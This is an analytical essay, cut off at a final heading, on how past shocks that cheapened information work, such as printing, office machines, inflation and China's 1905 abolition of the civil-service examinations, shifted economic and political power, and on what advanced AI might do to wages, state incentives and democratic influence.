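# Historical shocks that devalued information work and their political consequences

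## Information work and the power its scarcity gives

Information work is paid work whose product is text, records, calculations, decisions or advice. Scribes, clerks, bookkeepers, typesetters, civil servants and lawyers all do it. Jonscher, whose economic model has just two kinds of labour, classed as information workers all those whose primary activity is handling and processing information. He noted that this division roughly matches the usual one between white-collar and blue-collar jobs. For most of history few people could read, write and reckon well, and employers and rulers who needed those skills had to reward them with money or rank. Several times that scarcity, or the pay that went with it, collapsed within a generation or less. Scholars disagree about who gained power when this happened. Some expect owners and rulers to gain, since they can get the same work for less. Others expect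 power to spread, because cheap text and calculation become available to everyone. Still others think the outcome depends on the politics of each case.

A devaluation shock is a rapid fall in the real pay or the scarcity of a kind of work. Sometimes a machine takes over the task, as printing did with copying by hand. *From About 1440 -1470 the Production of Manuscript Books Increased*, published by History of Information, reproduces a count by Paul Needham in which dated manuscripts fall from 1,035 for 1466–70 to 309 for 1486–90. Office machines had a similar effect from the late nineteenth century. As they and mass schooling spread, the gap between clerks' pay and the lower pay of manual workers shrank. Typesetters, who assembled newspaper pages in metal type, had strong unions when computer typesetting began to replace them in the 1960s, but most still lost their trade.

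Inflation can also devalue information work when prices rise faster than salaries, even if there is no new technology and the work stays as useful as before. In Germany between 1914 and 1923, prices rose faster than the salaries of officials and other educated employees, and their pay advantage over labourers narrowed sharply.

Other skills are valuable largely because a rule rewards them, and a government can abolish the rule. China's government did so abruptly in September 1905, when it ended the examinations that had recruited its officials for over 1,300 years, as Jia recounts in *Did the End of China's Examination System Spur Its Revolution?*

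### A clerk, an employer and a machine

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose by doing without you. How much each side would lose depends on its outside option, which is what it gets if there is no agreement. Economists often work out the result with a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. The lecture notes *Labor Economics B* (Kudoh, 2025) give the standard version, in which the two sides agree on the division that makes the product of their gains as large as possible, with each gain measured from that side's outside option. If both sides care only about money and carry equal weight, they split the gain equally.

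Suppose a clerk's work earns an employer 100 a week. The clerk could earn 40 elsewhere, and the employer would get nothing from this work without the clerk. Together they gain 100 − 40 = 60 by agreeing. They split this equally, so the clerk's wage is 40 + 30 = 70, and the employer keeps 30.

Now a machine comes on the market that does the same work for 50. An employer who doesn't hire the clerk can buy the machine and keep 100 − 50 = 50. The gain from hiring the clerk shrinks to 10, and the wage falls to 45.

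| Situation | Clerk's outside option | Employer's outside option | Gain from agreeing | Wage | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 40 | 0 | 100 − 40 − 0 = 60 | 40 + 30 = 70 | 30 |
| Machine costs 50 | 40 | 50 | 100 − 40 − 50 = 10 | 40 + 5 = 45 | 55 |
| Machine costs 50, other jobs pay less | 20 | 50 | 100 − 20 − 50 = 30 | 20 + 15 = 35 | 65 |
| Machine costs 15, other jobs pay less | 20 | 85 | 100 − 20 − 85 = −5 | no agreement | 85, with the machine |

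The clerk's prospects elsewhere may well fall too, since other employers can buy the same machine. If those prospects fall to 20, the wage drops to 35, even though the two sides now have more to gain from agreeing.

With the machine on the market, the wage is halfway between what the clerk could earn elsewhere and what the machine costs. The value of the work, 100, no longer affects it. If that value doubled, the clerk's wage would rise from 70 to 120 without the machine, but would stay at 45 with it.

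Once the machine costs less than the clerk's outside option, no wage suits both the employer and the clerk. If the machine costs 15, the employer will pay at most 15, while a clerk with another offer at 20 will accept no less than 20, so the employer buys the machine and the clerk takes the other job. If machines then spread to that job too, the clerk's outside option falls, say to 5, and the two can again agree, at a wage of 10. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes this argument about AI that could replace people in every kind of work. The principle of comparative advantage, by which even the less productive party gains from specialising and trading, makes it likely that people could find some job, but it sets no minimum on what the job pays. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, agrees that the cost of the computing needed to reproduce a worker's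 skill would cap the wage, but expects the cap to be fairly high, with average wages above today's even as labour's share of total income falls towards zero. They disagree about which resources will be scarce. Restrepo assumes that computing power grows without limit and output grows in proportion to it, whereas Barnett thinks that land and energy will eventually limit production, so that each further worker, human or artificial, adds less than the last.

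An employer can get the lower wage without buying the machine, and the clerk still does the work, but for 45. Miklánek makes the general point in *Game Theory* that the parties' outside options determine the outcome even though neither party uses them in the end. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, tested for this effect in United States survey data, using an index of how easily machines could take over each job. He found that the threat lowered wages even where no employer had adopted the technology, and more so where unions were stronger. The union result fits the example, since workers who earn little more than their outside option have little to lose. However, such an index may also pick up other reasons why pay lags in some occupations.

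The FRBSF Economic Letter *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019) estimates how much automation has reduced the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, across the American economy. Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, fitted a model of job search and wage bargaining to data from 1985 to 2018. The labour share was about 56% at the end of that period. In their model it would have been around 59.5% had automation stayed at its long-run average. The threat of automation also raised employment in the model, because firms opened more vacancies when they knew that a robot could fill a post if no suitable person turned up. In the later academic version, Leduc and Liu (2024) argue that the threat strengthens in booms, and so holds wages back just when workers would otherwise be in a strong position to bargain.

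The substitute for a worker's contribution may also be another person. In an exercise by Miklánek, a worker brings in 30 euros an hour for a firm and has another offer at 10. If the two sides split the gain over their alternatives equally, the worker gets 20 euros. If the firm could instead hire a rival who would accept 5 and bring in 15, the worker gets only 15. A rival half as productive therefore lowers the wage by a quarter. Mass schooling could lower clerks' wages in the same way, with no machine involved.

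Workers can raise their wages far more by stopping the employer from using the machine than by winning a larger share of the gain. A union that secured two-thirds of the gain would raise the wage of the clerk who faces the machine from 45 to about 47. Blocking the machine would bring the wage back to 70.

Inflation and the abolition of a rule can also lower the clerk's pay, but they change different numbers in the same arithmetic. If prices double while the clerk's salary stays at 70, it buys what 35 bought before, a loss as large as the one from the machine and the poorer job market together. But the clerk is no easier to replace, so the next round of bargaining could restore the salary's old buying power. Abolishing a rule lowers the 100 that the clerk's skill earns the employer. If that falls to 60, the wage falls to 50, and bargaining cannot restore the value that the rule had created.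 Most of China's examination candidates, who had no official salary, lost the chance of one in 1905.

### Substitutes, complements and the share of income

A complement is something that becomes more valuable when another thing becomes cheaper or more plentiful. One invention can substitute for some workers and complement others, as a printing press replaces copyists and makes more work for proofreaders. The predictions of economic models of AI depend on the same distinction. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium (2026)*, the wage falls if AI is a perfect substitute for labour and rises if people and AI are close enough complements. Output per worker rises in both cases, but income shifts towards the owners of capital even where wages rise.

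Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, go further and find that a falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. This is hard to reconcile with Leduc and Liu, who argue that automation held wages down as it reduced the labour share. They disagree largely because they make different assumptions about how employers set pay. Autor and Kausik assume a competitive economy, in which workers receive what an extra hour of their work adds to output. Leduc and Liu assume that workers and employers bargain, so a better alternative for the employer can lower pay even as output per worker rises. The bargaining assumption seems more useful for studying power, because no single worker or employer has any power to lose in a perfectly competitive market. On either account, workers receive a smaller share of total income, though their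 wages may still rise.

### When cheaper work needs more people

A lower price also changes how much of the work people buy. The elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives from it a rule for employment. Suppose that output per worker rises tenfold, that wages stay the same and that competition makes prices follow costs. The price then falls to a tenth. If the elasticity is ε throughout, buyers want 10^ε times as much as before. Each worker now produces ten times as much, so the number of workers needed changes by a factor of

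10^ε ÷ 10 = 10^(ε − 1).

If each worker can do what ten did before, a trade needs about 70% fewer workers at an elasticity of 0.5, the same number at 1, and about 3.2 times as many at 1.5. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)*, AI raised productivity by 15 to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces. By the same rule, a gain of 30% would reduce the number of workers needed by about 12% at an elasticity of 0.5 and increase it by about 14% at 1.5.

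A trade can prosper in the early years of a new machine and shrink in the later ones, because demand for its product can become less elastic as the price falls. Bessen's rough estimates of elasticity in America fall from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. He argues that buyers have many possible uses for a good and value some more than others. When cloth is expensive, most people cannot afford all the clothes they want, so a lower price leads them to buy much more. Once they have clothes and curtains, a further cut adds few purchases. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so mills needed more workers. By 2011 the American industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed 16,000 production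 workers, down from more than 300,000 in 1958.

All this assumes that people remain necessary to each unit of output. If a machine can do the whole job, demand for the product may grow a hundredfold without creating any jobs, as Bessen points out. He thought this seldom mattered in the past. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. *Displacement Is Endogenous (2026)* describes a simulated labour market in which AI can fill jobs itself. At an elasticity of 1.5, where Bessen's rule would have employment grow, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, and reduced hiring contributed more than dismissals. At an elasticity of 4, unemployment rose by only 0.7 points, although AI did about a third of the work in both cases. Strong demand could still protect workers in the simulation, but it had to be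 much stronger than Bessen's rule requires.

A workforce can also grow without being powerful. If demand for office work triples while each clerk becomes easier to replace, more clerks work for lower pay.

### Why political power can take another course

Economic bargaining power is leverage over an employer or a customer, while political power is leverage over decisions that bind everybody and has its own sources. *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) divides political power into two kinds. De jure power comes from political institutions, such as a constitution that gives people the vote. De facto power is what a group can impose whatever the constitution provides, by revolt, protest or hired force. It depends on the group's wealth and on its ability to act together when each member would rather leave the effort to others. The paper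 bases its theory on wealth because economists have no satisfactory account of when groups manage to act together.

Information workers who have just lost their standing have less money than before, which should make them weaker, but they also share a grievance, which may make them readier to act. In *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, Bai and Jia (2016) found that after China abolished its civil service examinations, participation in revolution was higher in the areas where abolition had hurt more would-be officials.

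A fall in pay also affects each source of political power differently. A vote counts the same whether the voter earns 70 or 35. The power of a strike depends on how much the employer would keep without the clerk. Before the machine, the clerk's walkout cuts what the employer keeps from 30 to nothing, and afterwards only from 55 to 50. Officials who refuse to carry out orders have similar power over a ruler, but they lose it if someone or something else can keep the registers and collect the taxes. Inflation that halves their salaries does not in itself make them easier to replace.

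Tax revenue links the two kinds of power more loosely. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep wage earners content, but that reason weakens as income moves to the owners of machines. Force depends on numbers, weapons and whether soldiers obey, and a clerk's wage is a poor guide to any of these. High pay also need not bring political power, since a scarce expert may earn a high salary from a monarch who lets nobody vote.

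Political institutions usually change slowly, as Acemoglu and colleagues stress, but people who have grown rich tend to use their wealth to reshape them. A group that loses economic power may therefore lose political power only decades later. It may never lose political power if its members use the votes they still have to change the rules on machines, salaries or entry to their trade.

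## The case that owners and rulers gain

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman (1974) argued that employers can weaken skilled workers by reorganising the work, without waiting for a machine to replace them. A worker who alone knows how to do a job, he reasoned, can set its pace and is expensive to replace. If a planning department works out the method and writes instructions, the employer can hire someone cheaper to follow them. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution.

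His main example was the American engineer Frederick Taylor. Machinists in Taylor's day decided for themselves how to cut a piece of metal. Taylor counted twelve variables in turning metal on a lathe, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut. Starting in 1880, he ran at least 30,000 tests over twenty-six years. He put the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination for each step, and his machinists then had to follow instructions based on the tests. Taylor wrote openly that his system would reach its "full possibilities" only when cheaper men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines.

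Dividing the work saves wages because, as the mathematician Charles Babbage explained in the 1830s, an employer who gives a whole job to one person pays for the skill that its hardest part demands, even while that person does the easy parts. One of Babbage's examples was information work. During the French Revolution, M. Prony had to produce a huge set of mathematical tables. Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight people with a good knowledge of mathematics turned them into numbers, and 60 to 80 others added and subtracted. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no arithmetic beyond that, and they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more.

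Suppose five bookkeepers each earn 70 and spend a fifth of their time on work that needs their training. One bookkeeper could do all of that work, and four clerks at 30 each could do the rest. The wage bill would fall from 350 to 190. The firm could easily replace any of the clerks. It would still need the one bookkeeper, but four others who could do the same job would be looking for work.

Braverman thought that office work was even easier to divide up than factory work, because paper moves easily from desk to desk and calculations can be checked against each other. An early follower of Taylor reorganised the mail room of the Curtis Publishing Company so that each clerk opened 500 letters an hour instead of 100. The old bookkeeper had followed each order from the customer's letter to the final accounts, and so knew how the whole business was doing. After the work was divided, one clerk opened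 the letter, another checked the customer's credit and a third typed the invoice, and none of them saw the whole process. Computers continued this division. One bank with several branches cut its bookkeepers from 600 to 150 within eighteen months of installing electronic bookkeeping machines, while its data-processing staff grew to 122. Another bank lowered average base pay from $68 to $53 a week because a new machine job was so easy to teach.

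Critics replied that Braverman counted the skills that disappeared but neglected the new ones, and paid too little attention to workers' resistance. Others accused him of nostalgia for craft work, a charge he had already answered in his introduction, as Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out. He had also addressed the question of new skills. In the 1940s, punched-card machine operators learned to wire and run all the machines, much as an apprentice learns a trade. When computers arrived, managers split the work into grades, from systems analysts down to keypunch operators, who could learn the job in a week or two. The computer had combined many steps that clerks used to do separately, so in Braverman's account the new division was the managers' choice.

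The example shows that employers can break up a new skill soon after it appears, but not how often they succeed. Much of Braverman's evidence on offices comes from management handbooks, which record what managers hoped to achieve. In one small case in his own book, typists whose pay depended on the number of keystrokes got round their managers by pressing the space bar instead of the tab key. The shrinking of clerks' pay advantage does not prove him right either, since mass schooling may have caused it.

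### When owners no longer need many workers

The employers Braverman described still needed a large workforce, which could strike if it stayed united. Advanced AI, meaning AI able to do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people and more cheaply, would remove the need for that workforce. It would also take over the planning, so the planners, whom Braverman's divide favoured, would lose their positions too.

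In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect firms to replace workers with AI from the bottom up. They imagine a system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Most firms would first stop hiring juniors, then lay off the lowest grades after a bad quarter, and repeat this as the systems improved, until only the most senior executives remained. Firms that held back would lose business to competitors that didn't. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and inertia could slow the process. Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, what workers know but have never written down, which Drago discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). Taylor's tests suggest that employers can collect such knowledge if they spend enough time and money.

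People without capital now get ahead mainly by selling scarce skills to those who have it. Drago and Laine argue that if AI supplied those skills, capital, natural resources and control over AI would matter far more than talent, and whoever held them then might keep their position indefinitely. This would be an extreme case of power concentration, in which a few people or organisations gain control over decisions that others could previously influence or block.

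### The comparison with oil

The title of the series refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine attribute it to how little some governments gain from spending on their people. A government that taxes wages has a financial reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts, because it later collects a share of what people earn. A rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, gets much less back from a school. It needs to invest only enough to move the oil from the ground to the port.

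People who stay poor have little to bargain with, while the ruler can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have the same effect. They predict that as wages disappear, governments will depend on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems, and spending on ordinary people will bring in no revenue.

They also write that the curse is taking hold when other countries' government revenue comes to look like that of states that depend on resources. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By comparison, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in 2022 in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But the share of revenue from resources is a poor guide to how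 people live. Norway and Congo have similar shares, yet Norway has the second-highest score in the world on the United Nations' Human Development Index, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

Some researchers expect the rulers of oil states to buy off the whole population with generous welfare, and others expect them to neglect it. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, found examples of both. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a person and an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil wealth lets rulers neglect their people, and that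 rulers will do so unless they face a credible threat of revolt.

This is hard to reconcile with the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl's stronger claim, quoted in a discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, that a country's leading export shapes its economy, its society and what its government can do. It also contradicts *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI and lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

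Democracy can also prevent this outcome. Drago and Laine report that Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Following countries through a discovery gives better evidence than comparing oil states with others, since a badly governed country may depend on oil only because no other industry survives there. Norway had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and a critical press before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant.

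The research supports a narrower claim than the name "curse" suggests. Resource income removes one reason for rulers to look after people, and the outcome depends on whether voters or potential rebels can still give them another. Drago and Laine largely accept this, and conclude that democracy is probably necessary for avoiding an AI version of the curse. They doubt that the threat of revolt would be enough, because a ruler who grants welfare out of fear can withdraw it once the fear passes, and because AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make rebellion hopeless.

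They also think AI would be worse than oil in two respects. An oil state still needs people to guard the wells and staff the ministries, but AI and robots could do that work too. And oil runs out or loses its buyers, so Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries, and it has also begun to reform its treatment of women. A government funded by AI would have no such reason to prepare for a future in which it needs its people.

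Governments commonly own their oil or can seize it, and an oilfield cannot move abroad. Income from AI, however, would reach private companies first, and they might resist taxation or threaten to leave. Drago and Laine themselves expect the leading AI companies to have economic power that only states have had until now. Owners and rulers could then be rivals, and a ruler who needed support against a company might have some use for the public.

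*AI and the Economy* (2026) makes the more optimistic argument that AI will enlarge the tax base, so governments can collect more without raising tax rates and spend it on public goods. This is plausible, but governments may not spend the extra revenue that way. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person, and only Oman spent it on saving children's lives.

Governments may also look after people for reasons other than money. Drago and Laine name three causes of the improvement in how states treat people: liberal ideas, greater wealth and better technology, and the state's own interest in a free and educated population. They think the last has had more influence than people realise, because states that ignore it lose out to their rivals. They take an ancient example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a study of competition between states. Bronze was scarce, so only a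 small ruling elite could fight with bronze weapons. Iron could arm whole armies, and after it spread, power became less centralised and economic inequality fell. The example is about weapons and offers little evidence about schools or taxes, but it does show rulers treating people better when they needed more of them.

### Why the economy, culture and the state might fail together

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. People influence these systems on purpose, for instance by striking, arguing or voting, but also simply because none of the systems can run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence may matter more, although it is easy to miss because "we have never seen its absence".

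Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend, and consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP. If AI did the work, companies could sell mainly to one another and to the owners of capital. Ideas need people to hold them and pass them on, so a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with the communities that adopted it. AI could write and spread ideas that no human community had to live by. A government needs taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. If AI did the work, a government could tax AI profits and automate its police and paperwork.

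People might hope to use one of these systems to correct another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this often makes matters worse:

- Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising. The resulting laws and attitudes make it easier to replace more people, which brings in more profit.
- People who lose their wages may turn to the government for an income. The government then supports them instead of living on their taxes, so it gains power over them just as it loses a reason to listen to them.
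- If voters ask the government to restrain harmful AI-made media, they let it decide what people may see and say. If they give themselves more direct power over the government instead, its decisions will follow public opinion more closely, and AI-made media may have shaped that opinion.

Companies, governments and individuals can bring this about just by continuing to choose whatever serves them best at the time, even if nobody plans it and the AI doesn't seek power.

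Links like these could also work in people's favour. If all three systems start out fairly responsive, each might help to keep the others that way. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the links are neutral, and that competition pushes all three systems in the same direction by rewarding whoever replaces people first. Their argument therefore depends mainly on how strong that competition is, because the links would spread a loss from one system to the others but wouldn't start one.

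*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a later critique, argues that the theory depends on institutions being responsive enough today for people to correct them, and that much of it needs re-examining if they are not. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that present institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and they cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and public attitudes. Still, if institutions already serve mainly the rich, everyone else has less influence to lose. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026) extends the theory with another step, in which officials hand decisions to AI because people are slow, lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, and become less and less able to resist.

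### Could voters tax the owners?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, gives the most detailed reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that people could lose their wages without losing their income, because they would still own the capital and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. Because the change would be gradual, people would also have time to see it coming and respond.

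In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit argues that proposals of this kind all rely on some other system remaining responsive to people, when that system is also coming to need them less. Each proposal looks reasonable by itself because states can regulate economies and culture can influence states. But taxing owners to support everyone else, for example, requires a government that still answers to everyone else. The security of property also depends on the state that enforces it.

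Others doubt that voters control owners even now. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi's claim that "American voters were powerless against owners" despite universal suffrage, and concludes that democracy cannot hold AI companies to account. That conclusion goes too far, since democratic governments do tax companies, and Norway's has kept a huge oil income in public hands. But such taxes might not last once governments no longer needed workers. *Position* therefore recommends that governments tax AI before they lose the incentive to share the money. Drago and Laine add that a country that spent its AI revenue on a basic income might fall behind rivals that spent theirs on more AI.

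Competition between owners may not protect people who lose their income. If many companies sell AI, none can charge much more than its costs, and most of the gain goes to customers, but people need an income to be customers. Competition between employers improves workers' outside options only if employers need workers. Competition may also do owners little good. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not guarantee power when technology changes fast. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

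Kulveit and colleagues go further and suggest that eventually nobody might be in charge, because any company or state that kept people in control would lose to one that did not. Davidson finds this much less likely than ordinary power concentration. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and he expects their leaders to see the danger and agree on limits, provided their AI systems tell them the truth. But if the leaders are few enough to agree, everyone else depends on their decisions, so on this point his objection supports the view that owners and rulers gain.

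### What history can test

The view that owners and rulers gain depends partly on how governments would behave if they needed nobody, which no past episode can show. But it also depends on claims about what happens when one kind of work stops being scarce, and these can be compared with the historical record.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A cheaper substitute leaves the people who did the work with less pay or fewer jobs. | Scribes or clerks kept both, because demand grew or because the new technology needed their skills. |
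| Employers and rulers keep most of the gain. | Customers or new competitors took it, for instance if many small printers drove down the price of books. |
| Rulers stop protecting people whose work they can do without. | Governments went on paying or compensating such people for decades. |
| The losers cannot reverse the change or make the winners pay for it. | They succeeded through unions, votes or revolt. |
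| People who lose economic power also lose political and cultural influence. | Impoverished officials, writers or students gained influence after their incomes fell. |

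## The cases that power spreads and that politics decides

When a machine makes information work cheaper, the gains may go to a tenant who needs a lawyer or a patient who wants a second opinion, as well as to employers. Most people buy far more kinds of expert help than they sell, so cheaper information work could move power away from the churches, professions and offices that used to ration it. Other scholars think a new technology determines little by itself, and that the result depends on who directs it and how those who lose from it react.

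### What readers gained from printing

Eisenstein (1968) argued in *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* that printing changed what readers could know and whom they had to believe. A hard-working copyist produced about two books a year, so a reader who wanted twenty books needed a year's work from ten copyists. By her rough comparison, one printer before 1500 could serve twenty such readers. Her figures for Venice, where 268 printers produced two million volumes between 1481 and 1501, give about 370 volumes a year for each printer. A printer usually had several workers, so the gain per person was smaller but still very large.

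Readers could now also compare books side by side. A medieval scholar often had to travel to consult texts, and might spend years commenting on one. With more books at home, scholars could see where authorities disagreed. Printers issued ancient and medieval maps that contradicted one another, which encouraged people to work out which was right. When followers of one ancient philosopher attacked another, they supplied arguments that a sceptic could use against both. Eisenstein suggests that such comparisons help explain why Copernicus and others could remake astronomy in the sixteenth century with few important new observations.

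She thought the preservation of texts, which she called fixity, was possibly the most important change of all. Copyists introduced new errors with each copy, and a rare work could vanish in a fire. A book-hunter found a manuscript of Lucretius's poem *De rerum natura* in 1417, but that manuscript has since disappeared. The poem's survival was uncertain until a printer issued it in 1473. Thirty more editions followed before 1600.

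Fixed texts also mattered in politics. By 1237 people in England were already confused about which charter counted as Magna Carta. In 1533 a reader of the printed statutes could see from the table of contents how often later kings had confirmed it. Members of parliaments could then cite old rights against a ruler. But rulers also benefited, because their edicts became more visible and harder to dispute. Kings gave lay printers profitable privileges to print church documents that the clergy had previously handled, so the Church lost some of its control over texts to monarchs as well as to readers. Eisenstein also points out that the presses spread propaganda and occult lore along with scholarship.

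### Who made print reliable

Adrian Johns, another historian of the book, doubts that the press itself had these effects. Johns (2006) argues that people had to work to make printed books uniform and accessible, and that the machine was only one factor. He had made the case at length in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), much of which deals with unauthorised printing. History News Network gives one of his examples, a pirate edition of *Hamlet* in which the most famous line reads "To be or not to be, Aye, there's the point." Rogue publishers copied Galileo's drawings of the moon so carelessly that for the rest of the century readers struggled to find a reliable edition. According to *Pens and Heads* in the London Review of Books, Johns thinks a reader could not even know whether a book's named author would accept responsibility for its contents.

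Institutions eventually dealt with much of this problem. Whiki's *Johns 1998*, a set of reading notes on the book, describes how the Royal Society, the scientific society founded in London in 1660, assessed new work. One or more fellows read a book and reported to a later meeting, and the others relied on their judgement. The Society also kept a register of who had discovered what and when, an idea it took from the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's book trade.

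Eisenstein and Johns debated the matter in *The American Historical Review* in 2002. According to Williams's *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein* (2004), Eisenstein complained that Johns skipped hundreds of years and confused the arrival of printing shops in the fifteenth century with nineteenth-century industrial printing. Johns answered that he wanted to supplement her work, and that they agreed on the great importance of print.

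She had conceded part of his point in 1968, when she wrote that early editions varied and contained countless mistakes. But a printer could publish one list of corrections for hundreds of scattered copies, which was impossible for manuscripts because each copy had its own errors. Stallybrass, who defends her main claim, acknowledges that most scholars in the field think Johns discredited it. Johns's examples don't refute her point about corrections, however, because a badly printed book is still easier to correct than hundreds of different manuscripts.

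Johns's objection matters to the question of power even if Eisenstein was right about the press. Cheap books freed readers from some of the old gatekeepers, but also gave them more text than they could check. Eisenstein herself remarked in an interview, *Diálogo con Elizabeth Eisenstein* (Ralón, 2012), that the amount of text overwhelmed seventeenth-century librarians and scholars. Readers then needed someone to tell them which books to trust, and bodies such as the Royal Society gained influence by doing so.

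### Cheap expertise and the people who buy it

The modern version of the argument is about clients rather than readers. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* argues that AI that does legal work may leave fewer openings for junior lawyers, but means lower fees for most people. The New World's *Will AI destroy capitalism?* extends this to every business that profits because its customers know less than it does. It describes a scenario from the consultancy Citrini Research in which AI gives each shopper and bank customer the equivalent of a personal consumer adviser, and firms can no longer profit from confusing them.

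The New World also argues that AI gives workers more power in the short term. Its author no longer needs to pay a graduate student to compile a bibliography and sells the finished work at the same price as before, but the student has lost the job. This is one writer's experience, and the advantage depends on the price staying the same. If competitors save the same time, they can charge less, and the gain passes to their customers.

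How much power the client gains depends on who else has the tool. Suppose a landlord has always had a lawyer and the tenant has never been able to afford one. Cheap legal advice then helps the tenant far more than the landlord. If both already had lawyers, both save money but neither gains an advantage. And if the landlord can buy a much better system, the tenant may end up worse off. Clients may also come to depend on whoever supplies the advice. In the Citrini scenario, only the AI companies keep their monopoly profits.

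### Choosing what machines do

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that wages rise only if employers gain more by hiring an additional worker and workers have enough power to make employers share that gain. They criticise the belief that wages rise whenever output per worker does, which they call the productivity bandwagon, and reject the idea that a technology has one natural effect on workers.

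Suppose ten clerks answer 1,000 letters a week, and an eleventh would answer another 100. The firm buys a machine that answers all the routine letters, and two clerks deal with the rest. Output per clerk rises from 100 letters to 500, but a third clerk would add nothing, so the firm has no reason to raise pay to attract one. A different machine might find each customer's records and let clerks settle complaints that used to go to a manager, which would make an additional clerk worth more to the firm. Acemoglu and Johnson think that firms and governments can often choose between these two kinds of technology and have recently put too much money into the kind that replaces people.

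They argue that the people who make this choice are often those who can persuade others that their own vision serves everyone. One of their examples is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the Frenchman who built the Suez Canal. Because he had succeeded there, investors backed his plan for a similar canal in Panama, despite good evidence that it would not work. More than 20,000 people died before the project collapsed.

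Acemoglu and Johnson use a thousand years of history to argue that workers need power to get a share of the gains from new technology. Medieval lords and monasteries controlled the mills, so peasants gained little when milling improved. In the early industrial revolution, British output rose while wages stagnated, a period economic historians sometimes call Engels' pause. Wages rose faster later in the nineteenth century, as new industries such as the railways created jobs and workers gained unions and, in growing numbers, the vote.

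These changes happened at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much was due to politics. Rising demand, as in Bessen's cotton mills, could explain part of the job growth even if nobody chose machines to benefit workers. It may also be hard to know in advance which inventions will replace people. Still, demand alone cannot explain why workers in some places got a larger share of the gain than workers elsewhere.

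The book most directly implies that governments should stop rewarding firms for replacing people. Acemoglu and Johnson note that American employers pay much higher taxes on labour than on equipment and software. In the earlier bargaining example, a tax change that raised the machine's cost from 50 to 60 would raise the clerk's wage from 45 to 50. Acemoglu and Johnson also want stronger unions and public money for technology that makes workers more useful.

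In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about 0.66% over ten years. He expected firms to use it profitably for about 4.6% of tasks and save about 14.4% of costs on each, which multiplies to 0.66%. That estimate now looks far too low, because AI agents can do much more than the systems in the early studies he relied on. His argument about direction does not depend on it. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which he wrote with Johnson and David Autor, returns to that argument and holds that AI benefits workers most reliably when it creates new tasks for human expertise. They expect markets to produce too little AI of this kind without help.

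### Which side rulers take

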